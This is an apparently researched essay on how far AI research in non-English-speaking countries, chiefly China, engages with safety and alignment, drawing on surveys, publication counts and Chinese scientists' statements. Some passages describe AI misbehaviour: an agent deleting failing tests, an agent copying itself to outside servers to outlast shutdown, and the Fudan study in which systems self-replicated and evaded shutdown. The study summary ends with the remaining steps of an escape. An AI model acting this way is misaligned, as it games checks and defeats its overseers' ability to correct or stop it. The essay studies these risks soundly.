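# Whether AI research in non-English-speaking countries engages with safety and alignment concerns

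## What counts as engagement, and where AI research is done

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction, or loss of human control. Most of the early writing on the subject was in English, by authors in the United States and Britain, and people often claim that researchers elsewhere, especially in China, ignore it.

The claim matters because most AI research now takes place outside the English-speaking countries. It is hard to check because people use "safety" for different kinds of work, researchers can know about a danger without working on it, and it is not obvious who counts as non-English-speaking when most of these researchers publish in English.

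### The main terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious use or malfunction. The report reviews the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations. In one of its examples, several companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, so they released them with extra safeguards. Much safety work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

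Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent may have been able to repair the program, but it didn't do what the programmer intended. Bengio and colleagues add that the intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. These intentions can conflict. For example, a chatbot that steers users away from a political topic may be doing what its developer wants but not what its users want.

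Content safety means preventing illegal, offensive or politically forbidden output. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes a 2025 standard from China's internet regulator that lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Two named none and wrote about the government's efforts instead; the third named some. Content safety overlaps with the rest of AI safety, since bomb-making instructions are forbidden almost everywhere, but a model can pass every political question and still be dangerous.

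Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. One example would be an agent that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its operator shuts down the original. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the system must be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". If engineers tracked down the agent's copies within a week, the episode would fit the European definition much better than the stricter one.

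An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. Examples include an engineered pandemic that killed everyone and AI systems that permanently took power from people. The pandemic would not require a loss of control over AI, only a malicious person with a capable AI tool. People also use the term more loosely. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a Beijing law professor, Hong Yanqing, who counts the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as an existential risk without asking whether humanity would recover.

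### A field that began in English

Most of the ideas behind alignment came from a small English-speaking circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in the United States in 2000; it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, California. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Much of the early argument took place in blog posts and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a discussion forum started by Yudkowsky. A more technical offshoot, the Alignment Forum, followed in 2018. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the ideas to a wide public. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, restated some of them as ordinary machine-learning problems. OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic, which built the best-known safety teams, had their headquarters in San Francisco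 and London. A student in Osaka or São Paulo who wants to learn the subject therefore faces long English posts full of specialized jargon, many of them never published in a journal.

### Four levels of engagement

Engagement can mean awareness of the concerns, belief that they matter, research on them, or practice (what developers do with the systems they build), and none of these guarantees another.

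Evidence on awareness and belief comes mostly from surveys, and even specialists can believe that AI risks deserve concern without knowing basic safety concepts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet a third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 63 percent were as unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as only 21 percent, which conflicts with the paper's table, but the table is the safer source.

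Answers also shift with the wording of the question. In the same sample, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements. Only one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. Using such a survey abroad raises a further difficulty, because "instrumental convergence" is a term from the English-language literature described above. An engineer who has spent a decade keeping industrial robots from injuring people may never have encountered it, and a low score would then reflect unfamiliarity with that literature more than indifference to the danger.

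Evidence of research includes papers, grants, theses and workshops. Much of the debate relies on papers because they are the easiest to count, but they leave out work that companies don't publish. Evidence of practice comes from test results, documentation published with a model, and company policies. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out what a company plans to do as its models grow more capable. Such plans are weaker evidence than test results, and most of the commitments remain voluntary.

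A country's engagement with AI safety can look high by one measure and low by another. Consider a hypothetical country with 2,000 AI researchers and two companies that train large models. In a survey, 85 percent of the researchers have heard of the alignment problem and 70 percent want more work on it. But only nine of the 3,000 AI papers they publish that year, or 0.3 percent, deal with alignment, because the national science fund has no program for it and young academics who need grants work on something else. Both companies export to a market whose law requires tests for dangerous capabilities, so they run the tests and publish the results. Someone who counted only papers would conclude that the country ignores AI safety, while the survey and the companies' test reports would suggest the opposite. A change in the funding rules could also greatly change the paper count without changing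 researchers' views.

### Why anquan makes counting difficult

Chinese writers use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all anquan is the same"), borrows a distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The English name change marked a shift in emphasis that the usual Chinese translation would not show, because it uses *anquan* for both words.

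Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, argues that using *anquan* for both safety and security causes practical problems. For example, a safety case for a self-driving car might claim that the developer has dealt with every known hazard. An attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update could change how the car perceives the road, which would invalidate that claim. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask for a better list of hazards and never ask about the attacker. Zhao does not assume that Chinese researchers are unaware of the difference, but argues that titles, keywords and indexes have no consistent way to record it. Zhao proposes reserving *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security, while leaving the names of existing laws and standards unchanged.

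The distinction between safety and security is not entirely consistent in English either. Bengio and colleagues put malicious use under safety and reserve security for attacks on the system itself, such as the theft of a model's code, while Zhao puts misuse under security. A paper on how to stop people from tricking a chatbot into giving weapons advice would therefore count as safety research under the first scheme and security research under the second.

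Translators render the same Chinese word as either "safety" or "security." The Chinese drafters of a standard for generative AI used "security" in its English title, but CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used "safety" in most of its translation. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses "AI Security" in the title of a Chinese white paper that discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which an English reader would immediately classify as safety. Some analysts, such as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), write "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open.

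The word "safety" also covers a third kind of work, content safety. The generative AI standard, in CSET's summary, lists more than 30 safety risks, from biased algorithms and leaks of personal data to answers about China's political system. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from September 2025, covers a similar range. Sheehan and Singer find nearly 30 risks in it, including forbidden information, help with nuclear and biological weapons, and loss of human control. They also note that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

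Keyword searches can both overcount and undercount relevant papers. A search for the Chinese phrase for "AI safety" will also return work on hacking, data protection and censorship. An English search for "AI safety" will miss relevant Chinese work whose authors translated the title as "AI security".

The same ambiguity has led to disagreement over a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer read it as a sign that Chinese developers share the international concern about catastrophic risks. Colville doubts this, since 10 of the 17 also contributed to the content standard with its 2,000 test questions, and probably understood the word first in the sense used in that standard. The word covers both meanings, but looking at what the companies test for can settle the disagreement.

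### Who counts as non-English-speaking

"Non-English-speaking" can describe a country, a person's native language, or the language a person works in. Bostrom grew up in Sweden and did his best-known work at Oxford, so he is non-English-speaking only by native language. A professor in Tokyo may teach in Japanese and write every paper in English.

AI researchers in non-English-speaking countries normally write in English when they want an international readership, because the leading machine-learning conferences work in English. The local language is used mostly for teaching, standards, policy papers, informal debate and journals for a domestic audience. Databases often leave this material out. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* covers only articles in English, and notes that Chinese organizations' totals would probably rise if articles in Chinese were added.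 The Observatory's figures for safety research also cover only articles in English.

India and Singapore are hard to classify under any scheme. Singapore's official languages are English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and its schools teach mainly in English. In India, most people speak another language at home, but the national government and most scientific education use English. A researcher in Bangalore can read LessWrong as easily as one in Boston, so India should not be held back if the barrier to engagement is language. It would be held back as much as Japan if the barrier is distance from the institutes and laboratories where the field began.

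Most statistics sort papers by the country of the author's institution, which measures where research is done but not what language the researchers use.

### Each country's share of AI research

On that basis, the balance has shifted a long way in 25 years. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. A paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as four-sixths American, one-sixth Chinese and one-sixth French.

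| Place | 2000 (%) | 2015 (%) | 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 4.90 | 17.02 | 35.91 |
| European Union (27 states) | 29.53 | 23.22 | 12.40 |
| of which France | 4.82 | 3.82 | 1.66 |
| United States | 27.56 | 15.61 | 12.01 |
| India | 1.13 | 8.23 | 9.84 |
| Japan | 8.87 | 4.65 | 3.13 |
| South Korea | 1.80 | 1.76 | 2.99 |
| United Kingdom | 8.03 | 4.32 | 2.74 |
| Canada | 3.32 | 2.20 | 1.67 |
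| Singapore | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

In the 2025 column, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together account for about 16 percent of the world's AI papers, and China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea account for about 54 percent. The non-English-speaking countries therefore have a majority whether or not they include India and Singapore, which are harder to classify and together account for a little under 11 percent.

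The exact shares are uncertain. OpenAlex records an institution for only about 51 percent of AI papers, and the figures for 2025 are provisional. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, gives China 17.8 percent of AI papers for 2024, India 7.6 percent and the United States 7.3 percent. Hung's figure for China in the same year is 33 percent. Much of the gap comes from the 39 percent of papers that Stanford HAI lists as "unknown" and keeps in the total. Without them, China's share is about 29 percent, and India and the United States have about 12 percent each. The remaining difference is unsurprising, since Stanford HAI uses another method to identify AI papers, counts only those in English, and gives every country on a paper full credit.

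The number of papers a country publishes is a poor guide to its AI capability. China's papers are widely cited. Hung finds that its share of highly cited papers is larger than its share of all papers, and according to Stanford HAI, Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, against 46 for the United States. But citations measure attention, and neither papers nor citations show who can build a frontier system. A better indicator is the list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Stanford HAI's chapter counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea; an updated Stanford HAI web page gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. South Korea ranks third with 3 percent of the world's papers, while India, with a tenth of them, is not among the seven places in the chapter's chart.

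The mismatch arises because companies build most of the notable models, while universities write most of the papers. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025 but only about 11 percent of AI publications in 2024. By the chapter's count, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone produced 42 of the 95 notable models in 2025. Safety practice for the most advanced models therefore depends on far fewer people than the publication tables suggest. Several leading companies also no longer disclose how large their models are or how long they trained them.

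## What researchers and students say they believe about AI risk

Public polls about AI risk are rare in China. In one of the most detailed, two researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities, in April 2024. They recruited respondents through Treehole, an online forum at each university open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan (at most $2.80) each.

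### Students in Beijing

In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) report that 80 percent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. About 61 percent disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The students ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

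Corvino and Li modeled their survey on earlier polls, most directly a poll of US adults by the research group Rethink Priorities. They also cite US results from YouGov and from a 2022 Ipsos survey of many countries, so some rough comparisons are possible.

| Question | Students, April 2024 | US adults, 2022–2023 | Pollster for US figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% yes | Ipsos |
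| Should large-scale AI development pause for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against | Rethink Priorities, YouGov |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | 44% very or somewhat likely | YouGov |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Does AI cause you little or no worry in daily life? | 49% yes | 72% yes | Rethink Priorities |
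| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% for, 6% against | 70% for, 21% against | Rethink Priorities |

The students were much less worried about extinction than the Americans and less likely to support a pause, but more of them worried about AI in their daily lives. The students ranked AI last among extinction threats, as did US adults when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question.

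These comparisons are loose. The US polls on a pause followed a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The students answered a year later, when the letter was no longer in the news. Corvino and Li report agreement that extinction is possible, while YouGov asked how likely it was.

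Part of the gap between Beijing students and American adults may also come from comparing students at elite universities with the general public. Within the US, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, compared with 70 percent of voters, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

People can also be concerned about a risk they rank low. Corvino and Li asked students separately which AI risks concerned them most. Surveillance got the most first-choice votes, 27 percent, and existential risk came second. Someone can think that AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still consider extinction the worst thing AI might do.

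Some students may have answered cautiously. The survey was anonymous, but they had to give a WeChat ID to be paid. Corvino and Li identify the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as the politically sensitive ones, because the majority answers matched government policy. Support for regulation is also high in the United States, so the students' 85 percent support is not in itself a sign of fear. One of the two researchers later reported an impression that the students they dealt with were relaxed about taking part.

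The Center for Long-Term AI, a research group in Beijing, also polled people in China about the open letter. The halt proposed in the letter had the support of 27.4 percent, while 5.65 percent wanted all research into large models to stop for six months. If these were alternative answers to one question, about a third wanted some kind of pause, which is close to the students' 35 percent. Far more, 91 percent, wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

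Both polls are out of date. The leading models passed GPT-4 long ago, and the students answered five months before OpenAI released o1, which began the era of reasoning models. The 80 percent figure may not reflect what Chinese students think today.

### Researchers educated in Asia

Surveys of AI researchers are more direct evidence, and they don't show less concern in Asia. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series, which polls authors at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, which received answers from 352 researchers, 21 percent of those contacted.

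The researchers' main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 30 years among people who had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 74 years for North America. It took 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

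The size of the gap depended heavily on the question. Respondents from Asia and North America both expected truck driving to be automated in about ten years. For automating the work of AI researchers, the median forecast was 109 years among Asian respondents, 124 among North Americans and 80 among Europeans.

The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with 2,778 responses from authors at six conferences and journals and a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents from Asia now expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else. This round also has regional figures for how likely respondents thought AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent among people who had studied in Asia and 5 percent among those who had studied in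 North America or Europe.

I would not conclude much from a gap of five percentage points, because changing the wording of the question made the same difference in the sample as a whole. The median answer was 5 percent when the question asked about harm from "future AI advances" and 10 percent when it asked about harm from people's inability to control advanced systems.

Respondents also divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction was 5 percent in both the Asian and North American groups, but the median for "extremely good" outcomes was 15 percent in the Asian group and 10 percent in the North American group. The researchers from Asia were more hopeful without being less worried about the worst case, and the same may be true of some of the optimistic students in Beijing.

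These figures are weak evidence about China in particular. "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and region is based on where someone took their first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate working in California counts under Asia.

### Criticism of the surveys

Some AI researchers objected to the framing of the 2023 survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For several questions, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed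 out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Grace also said opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. The team had kept its invitations vague to avoid attracting mainly worried people, and it found no large response bias when it checked. The team acknowledges that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that small differences in wording can change the answers a lot.

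The criticism casts more doubt on the absolute numbers than on the regional comparison. Respondents from every region saw the same questions, so a leading question would probably have raised everyone's estimates. It could explain the regional difference only if it influenced people from Asia more than people from elsewhere.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, as an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* cautions that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The result is compatible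 with the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well worry more about misinformation.

O'Donovan and colleagues don't break down the answers about risk by country. About 8 percent of the respondents who named a country, roughly 300 people, worked in China. That would be enough for a rough estimate of Chinese researchers' views, although the survey was only in English and its response rate was under 8 percent. The team did find that researchers in Britain did not differ markedly from the rest.

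*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has even fewer Asian participants. It reports the judgments of 272 specialists in AI risk. Of the 211 who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe and 17 were in Asia. That is too few to show what Chinese specialists think, let alone Chinese AI researchers in general.

Many AI experts in general don't know basic safety concepts, which matters when interpreting any future survey from China. Among the academics in Field's sample, 70 percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If a survey in Shanghai found that two-thirds of academics didn't know the term, they would be about as well informed as those in Field's sample.

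### What four Chinese scientists have said

Several senior Chinese scientists have discussed AI risk in public, some of them for years. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language sources, covers Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI; Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China. Andrew Yao, among the country's most prominent computer scientists, has also discussed the risks publicly. All four think AI could become dangerous, but they disagree about when that might happen and what to do about it.

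Since 2015, Huang has written about machines that surpass people, at first hopefully. In an article that year, Huang imagined a "superbrain" that would help humanity overcome its physical limits, but admitted it might turn out to be a devil. Huang expects AI to match people in everything around 2045. In 2023, Huang signed the open letter calling for a pause. Two years later, Huang argued for speeding up defenses instead of slowing AI down, comparing this to building a stronger shield rather than blunting a spear for being too sharp.

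Zhou's main proposal is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should rise as fast as capability, so that progress follows the 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Zhou says safety work has fallen behind. Taken literally, the rule would require a laboratory in that position to move people into safety or slow its other work. Zhou also wants developers to build safety in from the start, though according to the essay, the main model from this program, SafeWork-R1, was trained much like other leading models.

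Zhang Bo said in a 2022 speech that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots came close to human intelligence, but had already lost it while the robots were still rudimentary. Zhang attributes this to neural networks being unreliable and hard to explain, and proposes a new generation of AI that combines them with explicit knowledge. At the time, Zhang dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. Zhang also thinks intelligence conflicts with control, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom. Zhang wants restrictions on any machine that surpasses people. As chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, Zhang has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

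Yao has backed the most specific rules. Just before the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, Yao and several other Chinese academics attending it signed a statement with Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio. The signatories warned that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and instant shutdown procedures. They also wanted developers to spend 30 percent of their research budgets on safety. In June 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

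Scientists in China avoid contradicting the Communist Party in public, and some repeat messages they have been told to promote. But where the leadership has no settled position, they have considerable freedom to say what they think. According to the essay, their statements about AI risk are unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners, since most were in Chinese and many were speeches to Chinese audiences. The essay's more plausible explanation in some cases is that the speakers want to look farsighted, especially those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance.

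### The cultural explanation

A popular explanation for Chinese optimism about AI is that Chinese culture makes a catastrophe seem remote. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article from September, reports that many people in China see doomsday warnings as distinctly Western. In its opening example, Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. The Straits Times' AI-generated summary adds that AI is considered part of nature in Chinese culture.

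If this were the main explanation, people who grew up in China should consider extinction less likely than others do, and they might also expect powerful AI later. The students fit the first prediction, but the researchers fit neither. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave extinction at least as high a probability as their Western colleagues did, and they expected human-level AI sooner. Their answers are a reasonable test of culture because the surveys sorted people by where they studied, regardless of where they later worked.

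Optimism about AI is also common well beyond China. Corvino and Li note that the students' views resemble those in much of the Global South, where countries have very different cultures. Experience of fast economic growth, or hope for it, might explain this optimism better than culture does.

In Field's survey, 35 percent of experts agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, so confidence in the off switch is not especially Chinese either. Agreement was 15 percent among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 41 percent among the rest. Reading the safety literature may have changed some minds, but people who already doubted the off switch may have been more likely to read it.

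Culture could still matter for the general public. Chinese-educated authors at international conferences read the same papers as their peers from other countries and often work abroad, so national culture may influence them less than it does other Chinese-educated people.

Lee (2026), of the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese officials mainly want to keep control of information and social order while spreading AI quickly. In Lee's account, a community concerned with frontier risks exists but has much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Companies worry first about breaking the rules on political content, which could put them out of business.

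Chinese researchers could be worried about AI risk even if Lee's account is right. An engineer who fears a loss of control may still spend the week testing answers about Tiananmen Square, because a wrong answer could get the product banned. Researchers could compare the two explanations with a Chinese-language survey of Chinese graduates working in China and abroad, covering both their beliefs and their work. If politics matters most, the two groups might hold similar beliefs but work on different things.

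### Who speaks for working researchers

None of these groups is a good substitute for China's thousands of AI researchers. The student survey was open to people in any subject, and many respondents will never work on AI. Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than Peking University students but were less likely to believe it would surpass human intelligence. This is a reason to doubt that students will move toward Huang's or Yao's views as they learn more.

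Signatories are an even more selective group, since nobody counts the people who saw a statement and didn't sign. Zeng Yi, who runs the Center for Long-Term AI, signed both the pause letter and a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and, as MIRI notes, warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. His example shows that a Chinese scientist can hold these views openly, but we can't estimate from it how many do. Self-selected groups can have very different views from other groups. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median probability of about 50 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey from which the question was adapted.

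Laboratory heads control budgets, so their opinions can affect what other people work on. Zhou's laboratory is one of the most active in China on safety and has done much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Huang has talked about safety for longer, but the Beijing Academy of AI has not produced much research on it. Even at Zhou's laboratory, a researcher may work on safety because the director wants it done.

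Working researchers occasionally describe their own views in public. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) discusses a blog post by Liu Shengyu that went viral in September 2026. Liu writes low-level code for AI chips at the Chinese company DeepSeek and expects AI to be able to do this work within a year. Liu fears that a few companies will control the best AI while everyone else has only weak versions, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent this. Liu keeps working because other companies would build the same systems anyway. These serious worries about advanced AI concern jobs and the concentration of power, so a survey that asked only about extinction would miss them.

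## China: counting papers on frontier AI safety

The best evidence of how many people in China do research on AI safety comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that tracks Chinese papers on the subject. By its count, Chinese researchers released nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in early 2024 and 57 in April 2026. Despite this fast growth, these papers still make up only about 1 percent of China's AI research. Most of the leading groups are at universities, and independent safety organizations remain rare.

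### What Concordia AI counts

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives the rules for the first year of the count, which began in April 2023. A paper or preprint qualified if Chinese authors had contributed substantially to it and it dealt with the safety of frontier AI. Frontier AI meant large general-purpose models, from about the level of GPT-3.5 upward, and specialized scientific models with dangerous uses, such as bioengineering models.

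Concordia's staff chose the papers and sorted them by topic. The most common topic was alignment, which they defined broadly to cover both what AI systems tend to do and whether their actions benefit society. The other topics were robustness (whether a model still behaves well under attack), monitoring (testing for dangerous abilities and explaining what happens inside a model) and "systemic safety", which ranges from the misuse of AI in chemistry to watermarks and deepfake detection.

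The count leaves out work on protecting AI systems themselves, such as preventing the theft of a model's parameters, so it avoids part of the confusion over *anquan*. It also leaves out papers on autonomous weapons and safety papers on smaller models. Excluding smaller models removes a lot of interpretability research, because people who study the inner workings of neural networks often choose small ones. Concordia AI gives this as one reason interpretability made up so little of the total.

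The count also depends on which papers are considered Chinese. One of the leading groups in the 2024 report belonged to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but the researchers who did the safety work were in the United States. Another belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory of an American company. Some of these papers would be excluded under a stricter definition, and a looser one could add work by Chinese researchers at foreign universities.

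Concordia wants the field to grow, so it has an interest in reporting a high count. But it published the list of papers with its 2024 report, so readers can check its classifications.

### How fast the number is growing

The 2025 and 2026 figures come from the latest edition of Concordia AI's report. Concordia announced its release in the *AI Safety in China* newsletter on July 14, 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main numbers.

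| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | seven-month average |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | six-month average |
| June 2025 | about 36 | single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | single month |

The monthly number of papers almost quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026. That is growth of roughly 80 percent a year, or a doubling every 14 months. Growth between June 2025 and April 2026 was slightly slower, at an annual rate of 74 percent.

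The growth rate for the last ten months is very uncertain because it is based on only two single months. Even with a steady average of 36 papers, some months would have 30 and others 42. If chance were the only source of variation, the two counts would be compatible with annual growth of anywhere from about 5 to 190 percent. Conference deadlines make the monthly counts vary even more. The rise since early 2024, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

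A change in definition could explain some of the increase, though. EconoTimes doesn't report whether Concordia used the same definition in 2026 as in 2024. Even an unchanged definition would include more papers over time. In 2023 many researchers ran their experiments on language models weaker than GPT-3.5, and a paper about tricking such a model into misbehaving didn't count. Today almost any model they pick is above that level, so the same kind of work now counts.

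Safety papers are a small share of Chinese AI research. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 counted about 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023, of which China produced 23.2 percent, or about 56,000. Fifteen safety papers a month, or 180 a year, would be 0.3 percent of China's total, and fifty-seven a month, or 684 a year, would be 1.2 percent. The true share in 2026 is probably lower, since China now publishes more AI papers than it did in 2023.

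Nobody seems to have applied Concordia's definition to American papers. The closest international comparison is the Emerging Technology Observatory's count for 2017 to 2022, which used a broader definition and classed about 2 percent of the world's AI articles as safety research. About 40 percent of those had American authors and 12 percent had Chinese authors. Hung's figures for all AI papers show no such American lead in 2015 or 2025. American researchers were therefore much more likely than Chinese researchers to write about safety between 2017 and 2022. The two sources divide credit between countries differently, but that can't explain such a large gap. The gap may have narrowed since, because the Observatory's figures end before most of the growth that Concordia recorded.

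### Who writes the papers

The 2026 report identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest contributor and co-wrote about one paper in ten.

In 2024 Concordia counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on three or more of the papers. Senior researchers are usually listed there, so the rule is meant to identify the people who direct the work. The number of key groups fell from 13 in 2023 to 11, although the number of papers was rising. Concordia had made its criteria stricter, dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. The increase from 11 to 28 groups is also hard to interpret, because with almost four times as many papers, more groups would reach the threshold of three even if no new group had entered the field.

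Concordia AI also tried to judge the quality of the groups. Eight of the 11 had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper prize at a major conference, or was among the most-cited 2 percent of scientists in their field. Established researchers had therefore taken up the subject, but these honors are weak evidence of the quality of the safety papers, since most were for other work.

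A count of papers probably also overstates universities' share of the work, since companies publish less of what they do. But companies don't seem to have large hidden teams. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. The two run a large AI safety community in China, and company employees take their courses, so they are in a good position to know. However, they were also looking for donations, and a shortage of staff helps their case for funding.

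### Three examples

Some of the papers deal directly with loss of control. In *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, and told it to copy itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end.

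Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves. One of them used a model with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. In a few trials, a system copied itself without being explicitly told to, or worked out how to survive a shutdown command. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had assessed some of their own models on related tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal.

The Fudan experiment covers only the easiest part of an escape. The models copied files on a machine they already had access to. To stay out of human control, an AI system would also need to get its parameters past a company's security, find other computers to run on, and avoid attention long enough to matter.

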